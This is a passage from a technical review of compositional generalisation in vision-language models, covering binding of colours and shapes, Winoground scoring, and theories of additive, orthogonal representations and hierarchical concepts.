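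Some of the correlation on yes-or-no questions may come from bias. When the right answer was "yes", LLaVA was more likely to give it if the words in the question had a high PMI. A model would show the same pattern without using the picture if it answered "yes" whenever a question mentioned things that usually go together.

There is also a more favourable way to understand the main result. The formula for PMI can be rearranged:

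PMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a | b) / p(a) ]

The term p(a | b) is the share of captions with b that also contain a. PMI therefore measures how much more likely a caption is to mention a broom if it mentions a dustpan. A model that uses context sensibly should recognise a blurry broom more quickly next to a dustpan than in front of a castle. This helps in ordinary photographs and lowers accuracy only when the combination is unusual, which is when compositional generalisation matters.

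### How both results can hold

CLIP's accuracy can depend both on how common each object is and on how well the objects go together. Each study measured only one of these factors, so neither tested both on the same answers.

The tasks also differ. A retrieval is correct if the right photograph appears anywhere in the first ten results, and one distinctive object may be enough to put it there. In the naming test, the model has to rank one particular category first, even though the photograph also shows another object it could name. A muffin on a rifle could cause a wrong answer in the naming test but make the photograph easier to retrieve.

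The largest difference is in what counts as new. With captions as queries, 17 to 44% of the test items contained a new set of objects, depending on the training data, compared with 89 to 98% with photographs. Wiedemer and colleagues explain that many photographs contain background objects that captions mention inconsistently. If a photograph of a kitchen contains ten of the listed objects, it counts as new unless some training picture contained all ten and its caption named them all. By this standard, almost any detailed photograph is new. Two objects could appear together in thousands of training pictures and still count as a new combination because the captions named only one of them.

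A set can also be new even though every pair in it is familiar. Suppose the training data contain dogs with frisbees, dogs on benches and frisbees on benches, but never all three together. A photograph of all three would pass the filter, even though each pair may have a high PMI. Wiedemer and colleagues mention pairs within larger sets as an open question.

Even for a single pair, a count of zero may be very weak evidence that the two objects make an odd combination. In a collection of 3 million items, an object that occurs 3,000 times and one that occurs 500 times would appear together only 3,000 × 500 / 3,000,000 = 0.5 times on average if they were unrelated. The retrieval tests also consist of real photographs, so somebody came across every combination in them, whereas Qu and Xie deliberately included pairs that hardly anybody would photograph.

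The two studies are therefore compatible. CLIP seems to recognise common objects about as well in new everyday scenes as in familiar ones, but less well alongside objects they rarely appear with. A direct comparison would test only pairs of objects on a single task, keeping the frequency of each object fixed and varying how often the two occur together, starting from zero.

### Which colour belongs to which object

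A model may recognise every part of a scene and still get the scene wrong. For example, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. Telling them apart requires binding, which means matching each colour to its shape. Binding already came up in Buzeta and colleagues' experiment with lists of coloured shapes.

The linear factorisation that helps with new combinations makes binding harder. If the vector for a whole picture is the sum of the vectors for its objects, then

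v(red cube) + v(blue sphere) = v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(sphere) = v(blue cube) + v(red sphere)

The two pictures get the same vector. Researchers call this a bag-of-words representation because it records which words apply to a picture but not how they belong together.

A model could avoid the problem by giving each combination its own vector, unrelated to the others. Red cubes would then never interfere with blue cubes, but the model could not derive the vector for a red triangle from those for other red things and other triangles. Good recombination therefore trades off against reliable binding.

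In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generative VLM represents combinations using shared colour and shape components or gives each combination a separate vector. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four shapes and four colours and compared the model's vectors for the 16 combinations. If the components are shared, a red L should be partly similar to a red T and to a green L. If the vectors are separate, it should be similar only to itself. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. (Both patterns make each combination fully similar to itself, so neither correlation would be close to zero.) In a crowded scene, the model's attention went mainly to wrong objects that shared a colour or a shape with the target. Its binding errors may therefore result from the same shared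 representation that allows it to handle new combinations.

CLIP's vectors may contain the information about which colour goes with which shape. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) explains that a linear probe can read this information from the vectors of one modality, but matching pictures with captions still fails. It attributes the failure to the complicated way CLIP combines concepts into objects, which an ordinary comparison of two vectors does not undo.

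### Binding with held-out combinations

Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, tested binding and new combinations together. They rendered simple scenes with cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones in eight colours, giving 32 combinations of colour and shape. They fine-tuned three models on some combinations and tested them on others.

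The models included CLIP, ViLT and Diffusion Classifier. ViLT is a VLM that, unlike CLIP, processes the words and the picture together in one transformer. Diffusion Classifier uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to choose between captions. It adds noise to the picture, has the generator predict that noise using each caption in turn, and picks the caption that gives the most accurate prediction.

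With two objects in the picture, the models had to choose a label that correctly describes one of them. For a yellow cube and a cyan cone, "yellow cube" is correct. In the easier version, the wrong options came from other held-out combinations, such as "brown sphere". The harder version had five options, including two that swap the parts: "yellow cone" and "cyan cube". A third task used captions about position, such as "cube left sphere", again with and without swapped versions. After fine-tuning, the accuracy on held-out combinations was:

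| Task | Wrong options | CLIP | ViLT | Diffusion Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | All other labels | 91.2% | 77.2% | 99.5% |
| Two objects | Other held-out labels | 80.2% | 99.3% | 72.8% |
| Two objects | Random and swapped | 23.4% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Left or right | Other held-out labels | 94.1% | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Left or right | Random and swapped | 34.8% | 25.5% | 38.3% |

CLIP could name a single object whose colour and shape it had not seen together, so it had learned the two separately. When the answer options included swapped parts, its accuracy on new combinations fell almost to the 20% expected from guessing. It got 75.4% right in the same test on combinations it had trained on, so what it had learned about which parts go together did not extend to new combinations.

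A more informative baseline than random guessing is a model that recognises all the parts but cannot bind them. It would rule out the two random options and guess among the other three, scoring 33%. Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored about the same on the held-out combinations, at 34.3%. Fine-tuning lowered its score, probably because some of the swapped options were labels it had just learned, and it chose those over the correct but unfamiliar label.

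ViLT did far better at binding than CLIP, probably because it can connect a word with a particular region of the image before choosing a label. But it was the weakest model on images of a single object, where it had to choose among all 32 labels and made errors such as labelling a cyan cone "blue cone". Pearson and colleagues suggest that having fewer options may have helped it in the two-object tests.

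None of the models handled positions well once the options included swapped captions. Their scores were close to or below the 33% that a model would get by recognising the two shapes but ignoring their positions. Part of the problem in CLIP is how it represents text. The nearest neighbours of "cube left sphere" among its text vectors included "sphere left cube" and "cube right sphere", which mean the opposite. Stable Diffusion also failed to learn the difference. After fine-tuning, it drew the cylinder on the left of the cone whether the prompt asked for it on the left or on the right.

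The held-out combinations were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, CLIP already recognised 87% of the single objects in the held-out test, so red cubes were hardly new to it. Some combinations are also harder than others. Novelty cannot explain why Diffusion Classifier scored 73.0% on held-out combinations but only 51.9% on trained ones with swapped options. The fine-tuning sets were also small, with 20 to 40 pictures per class for CLIP. The experiment shows that models do not automatically learn binding when they learn colours and shapes, but it cannot show how much a more varied training set would help.

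### The same words in a different order

Winoground (2022) is the best-known binding test that uses real photographs. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog". The model scores the similarity of each of the four possible picture-caption pairs. It passes an item only if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong ones.

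If the four scores were random, each of the six possible pairs of scores would be equally likely to be the two highest, and only one pair is right. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proves that chance is therefore 1/6, or 16.7%. Some papers give 6.3%, which would be correct if choosing the captions and choosing the pictures were independent, but both use the same four scores.

Versions of CLIP score below chance. *CompoSET* (2026) lists results between 6.8% and 10.5% for several sizes and training collections. A worse score than random numbers would get sounds strange, but it can happen when one caption suits both pictures slightly better than the other caption does. For example:

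| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Picture 2 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The correct pairings are on the diagonal. The model fails because it scores caption 1 higher than caption 2 for both pictures. But the gap is smaller for picture 2, so the model has picked up something about the difference between the pictures. If it had to use each caption once, it would get the item right, because the correct pairings have a higher total score (0.30 + 0.26 = 0.56) than the incorrect ones (0.25 + 0.29 = 0.54).

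Zhu and colleagues propose scoring models in this second way. This raises the score of SigLIP, a contrastive model similar to CLIP, from 10.25% to 67%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 69.75% to 91.38%. The score expected from chance also rises, to 50%, so SigLIP's 67% is modest, but it does show that the model has some information about binding. The usual human score of 85.5% comes from the stricter method, so it is not clear that GPT-4.1 does better than people. The second method also uses the fact that the two pictures need different captions, which someone using a model on a single picture can't provide.

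Generative VLMs do much better than contrastive ones on the strict score. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, reports 9.0% for CLIP, 27.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Qwen3-VL's score rose to 66.0% when a parser split each caption into statements of who does what to whom and the model first chose the statements that fit the picture. Swapping the subjects and objects in the captions lowered Qwen3-VL's score to 43.0% but CLIP's only to 7.5%, so Qwen3-VL relies much more on who does what.

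Contrastive models have improved more slowly. *CompoSET* also covers ColorSwap, a test with swapped colours. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP scores 6.0% on it, the same design trained on a public collection of 2 billion pairs scores 24.0%, and a larger model trained on that collection scores 32.0%. All these models score below 4% on What'sUp, a test of spatial relations. More data and larger models seem to help with colours but not with positions, which Pearson and colleagues also found hardest.

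Specialised fine-tuning brings limited gains. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports an average score of 52% for ordinary CLIP across a range of compositional tests, and 56 to 58% for the best fine-tuned versions. Those versions were fine-tuned on COCO, and several of the tests also use COCO images, so some of the gain may be specific to that kind of image.

Part of the difficulty comes from compressing a whole image into one vector. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that SigLIP scores 65.8% on a set of swapped captions where guessing gives 50%, while a generative model built on the same frozen image encoder scores 77.0%. The encoder's output must therefore contain some binding information that SigLIP doesn't use when it compares images with captions, unless the language model only picked the caption that sounds more natural. Training SigLIP to attend to each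 phrase about an object raised its score to 75.2%.

Wiedemer and colleagues point out that compositional benchmarks generally don't check which combinations occurred in the training data. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a model can bind parts in combinations it never saw. For example, the model might have learned from many pictures of dogs chasing cats, and even of cats chasing dogs.

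### Crowded scenes

Binding becomes harder when a picture contains many similar objects. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention*, asked three of Google's smaller models and 1,250 people whether a picture contained a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in 3D scenes. When the target was the only yellow object, the models were wrong less than 5% of the time, even with 256 objects. When the other objects included yellow circles and blue squares, the models had to combine colour and shape. With a third kind of object added, their error rate reached 40 to 50% in the most crowded pictures, close to guessing. The searches that were hard for the models were mostly hard for people too, but people took more time over them. The models came out in 2025 or earlier and had to answer without reasoning first.

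More recent models still make such errors in everyday photographs, though less often. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, collected 524 photographs with three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and asked questions like "What color is the leftmost car?" They counted a wrong answer as a misbinding if it was true of another object in the group. Gemini-3.5-Flash made this error on 5.8% of all questions and Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3%. The rates for the five open models ranged from 13.7% to 34.0%, with LLaVA-1.5-7B the worst. The two commercial models answered about 80% of questions correctly, so misbinding explains only some of their errors.

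About four in five misbindings came from the object right next to the correct one. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that neighbouring objects compete inside the model. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because most groups had only three objects, and the middle object in a group of three can only be confused with a neighbour. If errors were spread evenly and every other object were an equally likely source, about 60% would still come from a neighbour.

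If similar objects interfere with each other, processing them one at a time should help. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which VLMs made far fewer errors once a grid of figures was cut into separate images. Haputhanthri and colleagues got a similar effect without cutting the picture. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down the position, colour and shape of each object in turn before answering, and another to answer directly. The task was to determine whether a scene of 50 coloured letters contained a particular one, such as a blue H.

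The fine-tuning targets were six combinations of colour and letter. The test used ten other combinations of the same colours and letters, with between one and 50 copies of the target. Both versions were nearly perfect with one target, but only the version that went through the objects in turn stayed accurate with more. More targets should make the search easier, so the other version had probably learned a pattern in the training scenes. Going through the objects in turn replaces one large binding problem with a small one for each object. The model can then keep the shared vectors for colours and shapes that let it handle new combinations.

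However, the test combinations were not entirely new. In one published training example, the target is a blue H, but the scene also contains several blue Fs, and "blue F" is one of the test targets. The model had therefore practised describing at least one test combination, though not searching for it. The method also needs training examples that list every object in the right order, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that developers could write such lists for a wide range of tasks.

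## What must the data and the model's representation be like for combination to work?

CLIP performs well on new sets of common objects but less well on unusual pairs. Web data make it hard to find out why, because a pair that is rare on the web usually differs from common pairs in other ways too. Uselis and colleagues avoided this problem by training image classifiers from scratch on grids of combinations, like the one with four colours and four shapes, so they controlled which pairs occurred.

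Each experiment uses two concepts, such as colour and shape. Each concept has n values, and training includes k combinations for each value, so it covers n × k of the n² possible combinations. The classifier is usually a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a separate linear output for each concept. It processes no text. The images show coloured handwritten digits, simple flat shapes, rendered 3D scenes, or rendered animals against different backgrounds.

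The conditions favoured the networks. Every picture contains a single object, so the test doesn't involve binding. Uselis and colleagues also chose the stage of training at which each network did best on the test, so the scores on new combinations are closer to a network's best case than to what a developer could expect.

### More images or more combinations?

The smallest grid had three values per concept, and training included two combinations per value, so it covered six of the nine cells. The networks were nearly perfect on those six. On the other three, accuracy fell by 27 to 95%, except for one easier concept in each dataset, where it fell by only 3 to 17%. For handwritten digits, the drop was about 78%, leaving accuracy at roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

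A shortcut could explain a score below chance. If the red digits in training are always 0 or 1, a network can learn that a red digit is never a 2. If it relies on that rule, it will get every red 2 wrong. More pictures of red 0s and 1s would not correct the error, because they also fit the rule.

Uselis and colleagues trained networks on four times as many pictures of the same combinations, for example 30,000 instead of 7,500, but accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80% lower than on trained ones. This test was unnecessarily harsh because it used only one combination per value. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the label "square" could refer to either the shape or the colour, however many pictures there are. The result on photographs of real objects is more convincing because those networks trained on two combinations per value, and more pictures still didn't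 help.

Training on more combinations did help. With ten digits, ten colours and a fixed total of 60,000 training images, accuracy on new combinations was 66.0% when each value appeared in four combinations and 95.1% when it appeared in eight, even though each combination then had half as many images. For a vision transformer trained on the flat shapes, doubling the images from 60,000 to 120,000 without adding combinations lowered accuracy on new combinations from 66.0% to 57.3%.

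Raising the number of values also improved accuracy when training included all but one combination per value. This fits the shortcut explanation. A colour that never occurs with one of the digits rules out a third of the possible answers when there are three digits but only a tenth when there are ten, so relying on colour helps the network less.

However, accuracy also rose with the number of values when the number of combinations per value stayed the same, even though the shortcut should then become more useful, since two combinations out of ten narrow down the answer much more than two out of three. For concepts such as size and hue, the rise may be partly because more values lie closer together, so each new combination has more similar ones in training. That would not explain an improvement on digits, which have no such order.

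### Three phases of learning

Uselis and colleagues also examined how the networks represent the pictures. They asked how close the vectors come to a linear factorisation, where the parts simply add up. Their measure is

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − u(colour of x) − u(shape of x)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

f(x) is the network's vector for picture x, f̄ is the average over all pictures, and u(red) and u(square) are the vectors for the parts "red" and "square". All vectors are measured from the same average. R² is 1 if the part vectors add up exactly to each picture's vector, and 0 if they predict it no better than the overall average does.

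As the share of combinations in training grew, the networks went through roughly three phases:

| Combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe trained on all combinations | Accuracy of the network on new combinations | Structure of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Tangled |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% | Partly additive |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, colour and shape directions nearly at right angles |

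The phase boundaries are approximate. In their summary, Uselis and colleagues start the second phase at 10% and give two different limits for how close to perpendicular the directions must be in the third phase.

In the second phase, the network has information about both concepts but often can't use it on new combinations. A probe trained on every combination can recover both concepts almost perfectly from the network's vectors, so the vectors contain the information. But the network's output layer learned its rule from only the combinations in the training data, and that rule often fails on the others. Additive vectors would solve this problem because the difference between red and blue would be the same for every shape.

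The phases don't prove that additive structure causes the better accuracy, since both increase with the share of combinations used in training. Additive vectors are useful because they should make it unnecessary to train on most combinations, but these networks developed them only after doing so.

### Filling in the missing cells

With additive vectors, a few trained combinations can determine the rest. Take three colours and three shapes, with six trained cells and invented vectors of two numbers each:

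| | square | circle | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (3, 3) | held out | (5, 4) |
| blue | held out | (2, 2) | (3, 5) |
| green | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | held out |

The vector for a red circle follows from three trained cells:

v(red circle) = v(red triangle) − v(blue triangle) + v(blue circle)

= (5, 4) − (3, 5) + (2, 2) = (4, 1)

Subtracting the blue triangle from the red one cancels the triangle and leaves the step from blue to red, (2, −1). Adding this step to the blue circle gives the red circle. The same method gives (1, 4) for the blue square and (2, 4) for the green triangle.

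We can also calculate the red circle's vector using the green shapes: v(red square) − v(green square) + v(green circle) = (3, 3) − (0, 3) + (1, 1) = (4, 1). The two results agree because the vectors in the table are exactly additive. In a real network they would usually differ somewhat, and the size of the difference shows how far the network is from a linear factorisation.

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to classify every other combination correctly, however many values there are. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that would be 200 combinations out of 10,000. In the proof, they average the vectors of all pictures of each training combination, which removes the effect of position and other details. They then solve a system of equations for the part vectors and build a classifier that predicts each concept separately.

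The result assumes that the vectors are exactly additive and that the part vectors are as independent of each other as possible, meaning that the 2n part vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions. Three colours and three shapes therefore need at least five dimensions, instead of the two in the example. Without this independence, if the step from blue to red were the same as the step from square to circle, a red square and a blue circle would have the same vector, and no classifier could tell them apart. Uselis and colleagues note that the independence assumption can fail when there are very many values.

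### When the trained combinations form separate blocks

The proof needs one more condition, which the statement of the result leaves out. In this grid, every colour and every shape also occurs in exactly two trained combinations:

| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | trained | trained | held out | held out |
| blue | trained | trained | held out | held out |
| green | held out | held out | trained | trained |
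| yellow | held out | held out | trained | trained |

When the trained cells form two blocks with no colour or shape in common, adding or subtracting trained cells cannot give the vector for a red triangle. Adding any vector s to red and blue and subtracting it from square and circle leaves every trained cell unchanged, because the two changes cancel. But it moves the vector for a red triangle by s, so the training data are consistent with any position for that vector.

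The same ambiguity arises for a classifier. It can learn to tell red from blue, because both occur with squares. But red and blue never occur with triangles or stars, so the training data don't determine whether the classifier should tell "red or blue" from "green or yellow" by colour or by shape. It might label a red triangle green because triangles always came with green or yellow.

The proof considers only one arrangement, in which the first colour goes with the first two shapes, the second colour with the second and third shapes, and so on, until the last colour goes with the last shape and the first. This links all the cells in a single ring. The resulting equations do not fully determine the 2n part vectors, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves every colour-shape sum unchanged. Uselis and colleagues' claim that the equations have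 full rank is therefore slightly too strong. A later paper by the same group, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), gives the correct maximum rank for two concepts, 2n − 1.

In a ring, this remaining freedom is harmless because it changes no combination, trained or new. With two blocks, the rank falls to 2n − 2, and the additional freedom does change the new combinations. The correct condition is therefore that the trained cells are connected, meaning that any trained cell can be reached from any other by moving along rows and columns and stopping only on trained cells. In the grid above, adding the red triangle to the training data would connect the blocks and determine the other seven missing cells. When each attribute has three values and each value appears in two trained combinations, the cells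 are always connected.

In the 2025 experiments, every grid with two or more combinations per value was connected. Grids with only one combination per value were disconnected, because no trained cell shared a row or column with another, and the networks did badly on them. None of the grids had larger separate blocks like those above. Web data may well come close to forming such blocks in places. For example, fish and coral appear under water, while camels and cacti appear in deserts. A few unusual pictures linking such groups could help more than many additional ordinary ones.

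### Why right angles matter

Additive vectors guarantee that a correct classifier exists, but ordinary training may not find it. Suppose that colour and shape have two values each and that the red circle is missing from training. Here are two possible sets of vectors:

| | Right-angled | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| blue square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| blue circle | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
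| red circle (held out) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

Both sets are additive. Going from red to blue always adds (2, 0), and going from square to circle adds (0, 1) in the first set and (2, 1) in the second.

With a common loss function, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) moves a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. This boundary crosses the shortest line between the two classes at its midpoint, at a right angle. In both sets, that line runs from the red square to the blue square, so the boundary is x = 1. The red circle is at x = 0 in the right-angled set, which is on the red side, but at x = 2 in the slanted set, where the classifier labels it blue.

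The slanted set has a better boundary, the line x − 2y = 1, which separates both red objects from both blue ones. Training would find this line if the blue circle were missing instead of the red one, so success with slanted vectors depends on which combination is missing.

### What generalisation requires

The 2026 paper turns the question of the 2025 proof around. Instead of asking what additive vectors make possible, it asks what must be true of a model's vectors if the model does generalise. It sets three requirements:

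- Divisibility: every combination has a region of its own in the space of vectors, so that a classifier can give it the right labels.
- Transferability: a classifier trained on any valid set of combinations gets all the others right too.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different valid sets assign the same probabilities to the labels of any picture.

Transferability already implies divisibility. The paper lists divisibility separately because it determines how many dimensions a model needs.

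Uselis and colleagues prove that a model can meet these requirements only if its vectors are additive and the steps for different concepts are at right angles to each other. The theorem covers concepts with two values, linear classifiers and training by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probabilities for correct labels. The training set can contain either just over half of all combinations, chosen in any way, or a single combination and all those that differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, these two kinds of set contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations. The written proof is for the smaller kind.

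If a training set contains only one blue object, that object must lie on the edge of a maximum-margin classifier's margin, because the nearest examples of each class always do. Every object is the only one of its colour in some valid training set, and stability requires the boundary to be the same for all of these sets. All blue objects must therefore be equally far from the colour boundary, whatever their shape or size, and so must all red ones.

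The proof then shows that the shortest line from the single blue object to the red ones ends at the one that differs from it only in colour. This line always has the same length and is at right angles to the colour boundary. The step from blue to red is therefore the same for every shape and size, so the vectors are additive. Changing the shape does not change the distance from the colour boundary, so the step for shape must be parallel to that boundary and at right angles to the step for colour.

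The converse also holds under the same conditions. If the vectors are additive and the steps are at right angles, ordinary training on either kind of set leads to the correct classifier for all combinations. This is stronger than the 2025 result, which showed only that such a classifier could be constructed.

### How many dimensions a model needs

Divisibility alone requires at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. Each concept with two values needs one boundary, and c boundaries have to divide the space into 2^c regions, one for each combination. In a plane, three straight lines create at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations. In general, c boundaries in d dimensions create at most

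C(c, 0) + C(c, 1) + … + C(c, d)

regions, where C(c, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the c boundaries. The sum reaches 2^c only when d is at least c.

The minimum number of dimensions doesn't depend on how many values each concept has. For example, a hundred sizes can lie along one line, with a classifier that picks the nearest size. Uselis and colleagues optimised vectors directly to see how close training comes to this minimum. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, about c dimensions were usually enough. With the loss used by SigLIP, which treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, the vectors needed about twice as many.

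The minimum number of dimensions is much higher if every correct label must get the same high score and every wrong label the same low one, so that "red" scores equally high for all red objects. With c concepts that each have n values, this takes 1 + c(n − 1) dimensions. Ten concepts with 100 values each would need 991, but the vectors in a widely used version of CLIP have only 768. Such models therefore easily have room for all the combinations, but they may not have enough dimensions to score every label this uniformly.

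### Measurements in trained encoders

The networks in the grid experiments were trained from scratch. A model that has learned from millions of other pictures might already have additive vectors, in which case two combinations per value would be enough for a new task. In the 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues tested this by calculating part vectors from two combinations per value and using them to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% on some concept, but no encoder was perfect on everything. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from pictures without text, did best on shape, size and orientation.

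Training a small classifier on the encoders' vectors gave similar results. On abstract shapes, CLIP's accuracy on new combinations rose from 64% when the classifier trained on a quarter of the combinations to 84% when it trained on 93%. The largest DINO model improved from 70% to 95%. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 80% with nearly the same share of combinations, so pretraining on general images did not make varied training unnecessary. The tested combinations were new to the classifier, but the encoder's training data may have included some of them.

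For the 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues measured the vectors of many CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on three image datasets with four to seven concepts each. The trained models had an R² of about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights. Their R² was higher than the random network's on every dataset, but far below 1.

R² can be high because one concept dominates the vectors. In an invented example in the paper, the vectors contain nothing about one of two concepts, yet R² is 0.991. The measurements therefore use whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening lowers the example's score to 0.564, which is still within the range of the real models' scores. Those scores don't mean that the models are halfway to a linear factorisation, and comparing them with the scores for random weights is more informative than the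 values alone.

To measure the angles, Uselis and colleagues took the average size of the cosine between part directions, which is 0 at a right angle. It was about 0.09 to 0.12, or roughly 84 degrees, across different concepts such as colour and size, and about 0.53 to 0.55 within a concept. Some of this closeness to a right angle across concepts would be expected by chance, because the average for two random directions in 768 dimensions is only about 0.03. But in the network with random weights, the average across concepts was 0.32, so training evidently moved the directions apart.

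Models with a higher R² also did better on new combinations in all three datasets. Uselis and colleagues measured this by training linear probes on 10% of the combinations and testing them on others. The trend also appeared with training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect. It appeared again when CLIP-style models used text prompts instead of trained probes, including on a collection of unusual adjective-noun pairs. The paper plots the relationship but gives no correlation coefficient, so it's hard to say how strong it is.

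The correlation doesn't show that additive vectors cause better generalisation. Larger models or better training data might improve both. The two measures also both depend on the probes, since Uselis and colleagues calculate R² only within the directions the probes use. If a probe learns poor directions, its accuracy falls, and R² may fall with it. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical encoders, push one of them towards additive vectors, and compare their accuracy on held-out combinations.

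### What the theorem leaves out

Stability is the most demanding of the three requirements. Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation, since real classifiers trained on different data rarely agree exactly. They show that the theorem depends on it by constructing sets of vectors that a linear classifier can label perfectly although R² is only 0.32. This is possible because each vector can lie anywhere on the right side of the boundaries. A model can therefore be right about every combination without being additive, although small changes in the data might then cause errors.

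The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed and only the classifier is retrained. In practice, developers train an encoder once, on one dataset, and no one knows how training on a different dataset would have changed it.

Linear classifiers are a natural assumption for CLIP, where a caption's vector acts as one. LLaVA, a generative VLM, instead passes many feature vectors to a language model, which processes them non-linearly together with the question. Uselis and colleagues can treat non-linear layers as part of the encoder, but their theory requires a picture's vector to depend only on the picture. In a generative VLM, the vector from which the model produces its answer also depends on the question.

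The 2026 paper opens with the example that photographs often show a cat on a person but rarely a person on a cat. Its theory explains what a model needs to recognise a cat and a person in both pictures, but it doesn't cover which is on top. The paper acknowledges that a list of concepts leaves out such relations. This is another case of the binding problem, because a plain sum of "cat" and "person" is the same for both pictures.

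### When the parts change each other

Some combinations are hard to describe as a sum even when they contain only one object. Melted cheese and a melted candle look different in ways that depend on the material, so the step from solid to melted may differ between them. If so, adding the step for cheese to an apple would not give a melted apple.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, offer a theory of how models could handle parts that affect each other. In their example, someone who has never seen a peacock eat rice can imagine it after seeing a chicken eat rice, because both birds have a beak. The theory describes a hierarchy in which high-level concepts such as "peacock" lead to lower-level ones such as a beak, wings and a colourful tail, and these determine the image. "Beak" and "rice" together produce pecking, by a process that can take any form, not only a sum.

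The central theorem gives a condition under which a model that matches the true process on its training data also gets a new combination right. Every element of the hierarchy must receive inputs that already occurred in some training example, but different elements can rely on different examples:

| Element | Inputs | Where training covers them |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tail | Peacock | Pictures of peacocks |
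| Pecking | Beak and rice | Pictures of chickens eating rice |

New combinations are easier when each element depends on few others, which Kong and colleagues call sparsity. If pecking depended on the beak, the tail and the rice together, the pictures of chickens would no longer be enough, because no chicken has a peacock's tail. Kong and colleagues also prove that a model can in principle recover the hierarchy from pictures and captions. The proof relies on strong assumptions. For example, concepts on the same level may influence each other only through the level above, and the picture must preserve all the information in the hierarchy.

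The two theories differ less than they appear to. Kong and colleagues mainly criticise earlier theories in which concepts add up in an image's pixels. Uselis and colleagues require concepts to add up only in a model's internal vectors, which come from many non-linear steps. An encoder's early layers could learn how beaks interact with rice, and the encoder could still produce additive vectors for "peacock" and "rice" at the end.

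The two accounts suggest collecting different data. On the additive account, the trained combinations need to be varied and connected. On the hierarchical account, training has to include an example of each interaction, and no amount of variety can make up for a missing one. A thousand pictures of peacocks in different places and beside different objects would connect "peacock" to many other concepts without showing how a beak picks up a grain.

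Kong and colleagues tested these ideas only indirectly, and in image generation rather than recognition. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to use the overall description first and detailed descriptions of the parts later. They also added a penalty for overlap between the parts in the image, as a stand-in for sparsity. On a benchmark of 1,065 detailed prompts, their model scored 79.3, compared with 74.9 for the best earlier model in their main comparison.

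Removing the penalty gave mixed results. The score for relations between objects was 87.1 without it and 86.8 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The penalty did not help with individual objects either, but scores in two other categories were about two points higher with it. The benchmark uses complicated prompts in general rather than combinations known to be missing from the training data. A good score may therefore reflect better use of detailed descriptions, which the model was also given during fine-tuning.

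A grid experiment could test the theories against each other. It would pair an object's material with its state, such as whole, melted or cut, because these concepts affect each other's appearance. If networks trained on most combinations still developed additive vectors and recognised the rest, the additive account would extend to concepts that interact. If they succeeded only on materials that melt like one they had trained on, the hierarchical account would fit better.

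## Do skills trained separately combine into a task never trained?

To recognise a red triangle, a model has to identify a colour and a shape, and neither depends on the other. In other tasks, one step uses the result of another. For example, to find the area of a triangle in a picture, a model has to read off the base and height and use them to calculate the area. This is a composed task if the model learned to read measurements from pictures and to calculate areas from written descriptions, but was never trained to do both together.

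A correct answer is good evidence that a model combined skills only if the composed task appeared in neither pretraining (the training before fine-tuning) nor fine-tuning. The model should also do better than a model that learned only one of the skills, since one skill may be enough to answer some questions. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

### Adding up areas on a grid

In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test called ComPABench from two simple tasks. In one, the model calculates the areas of squares, rectangles, right triangles and trapezoids with labelled sides. In the other, it finds the shape closest to a given one on a grid and states its position. The combined task is to find the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour. For example, a red square with sides of 4 might be two cells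 away from a blue 3 × 5 rectangle and five cells from a green triangle. The model has to pick the rectangle and add its area to the square's, 16 + 15 = 31. Every task has one version with a picture and one with a written description.

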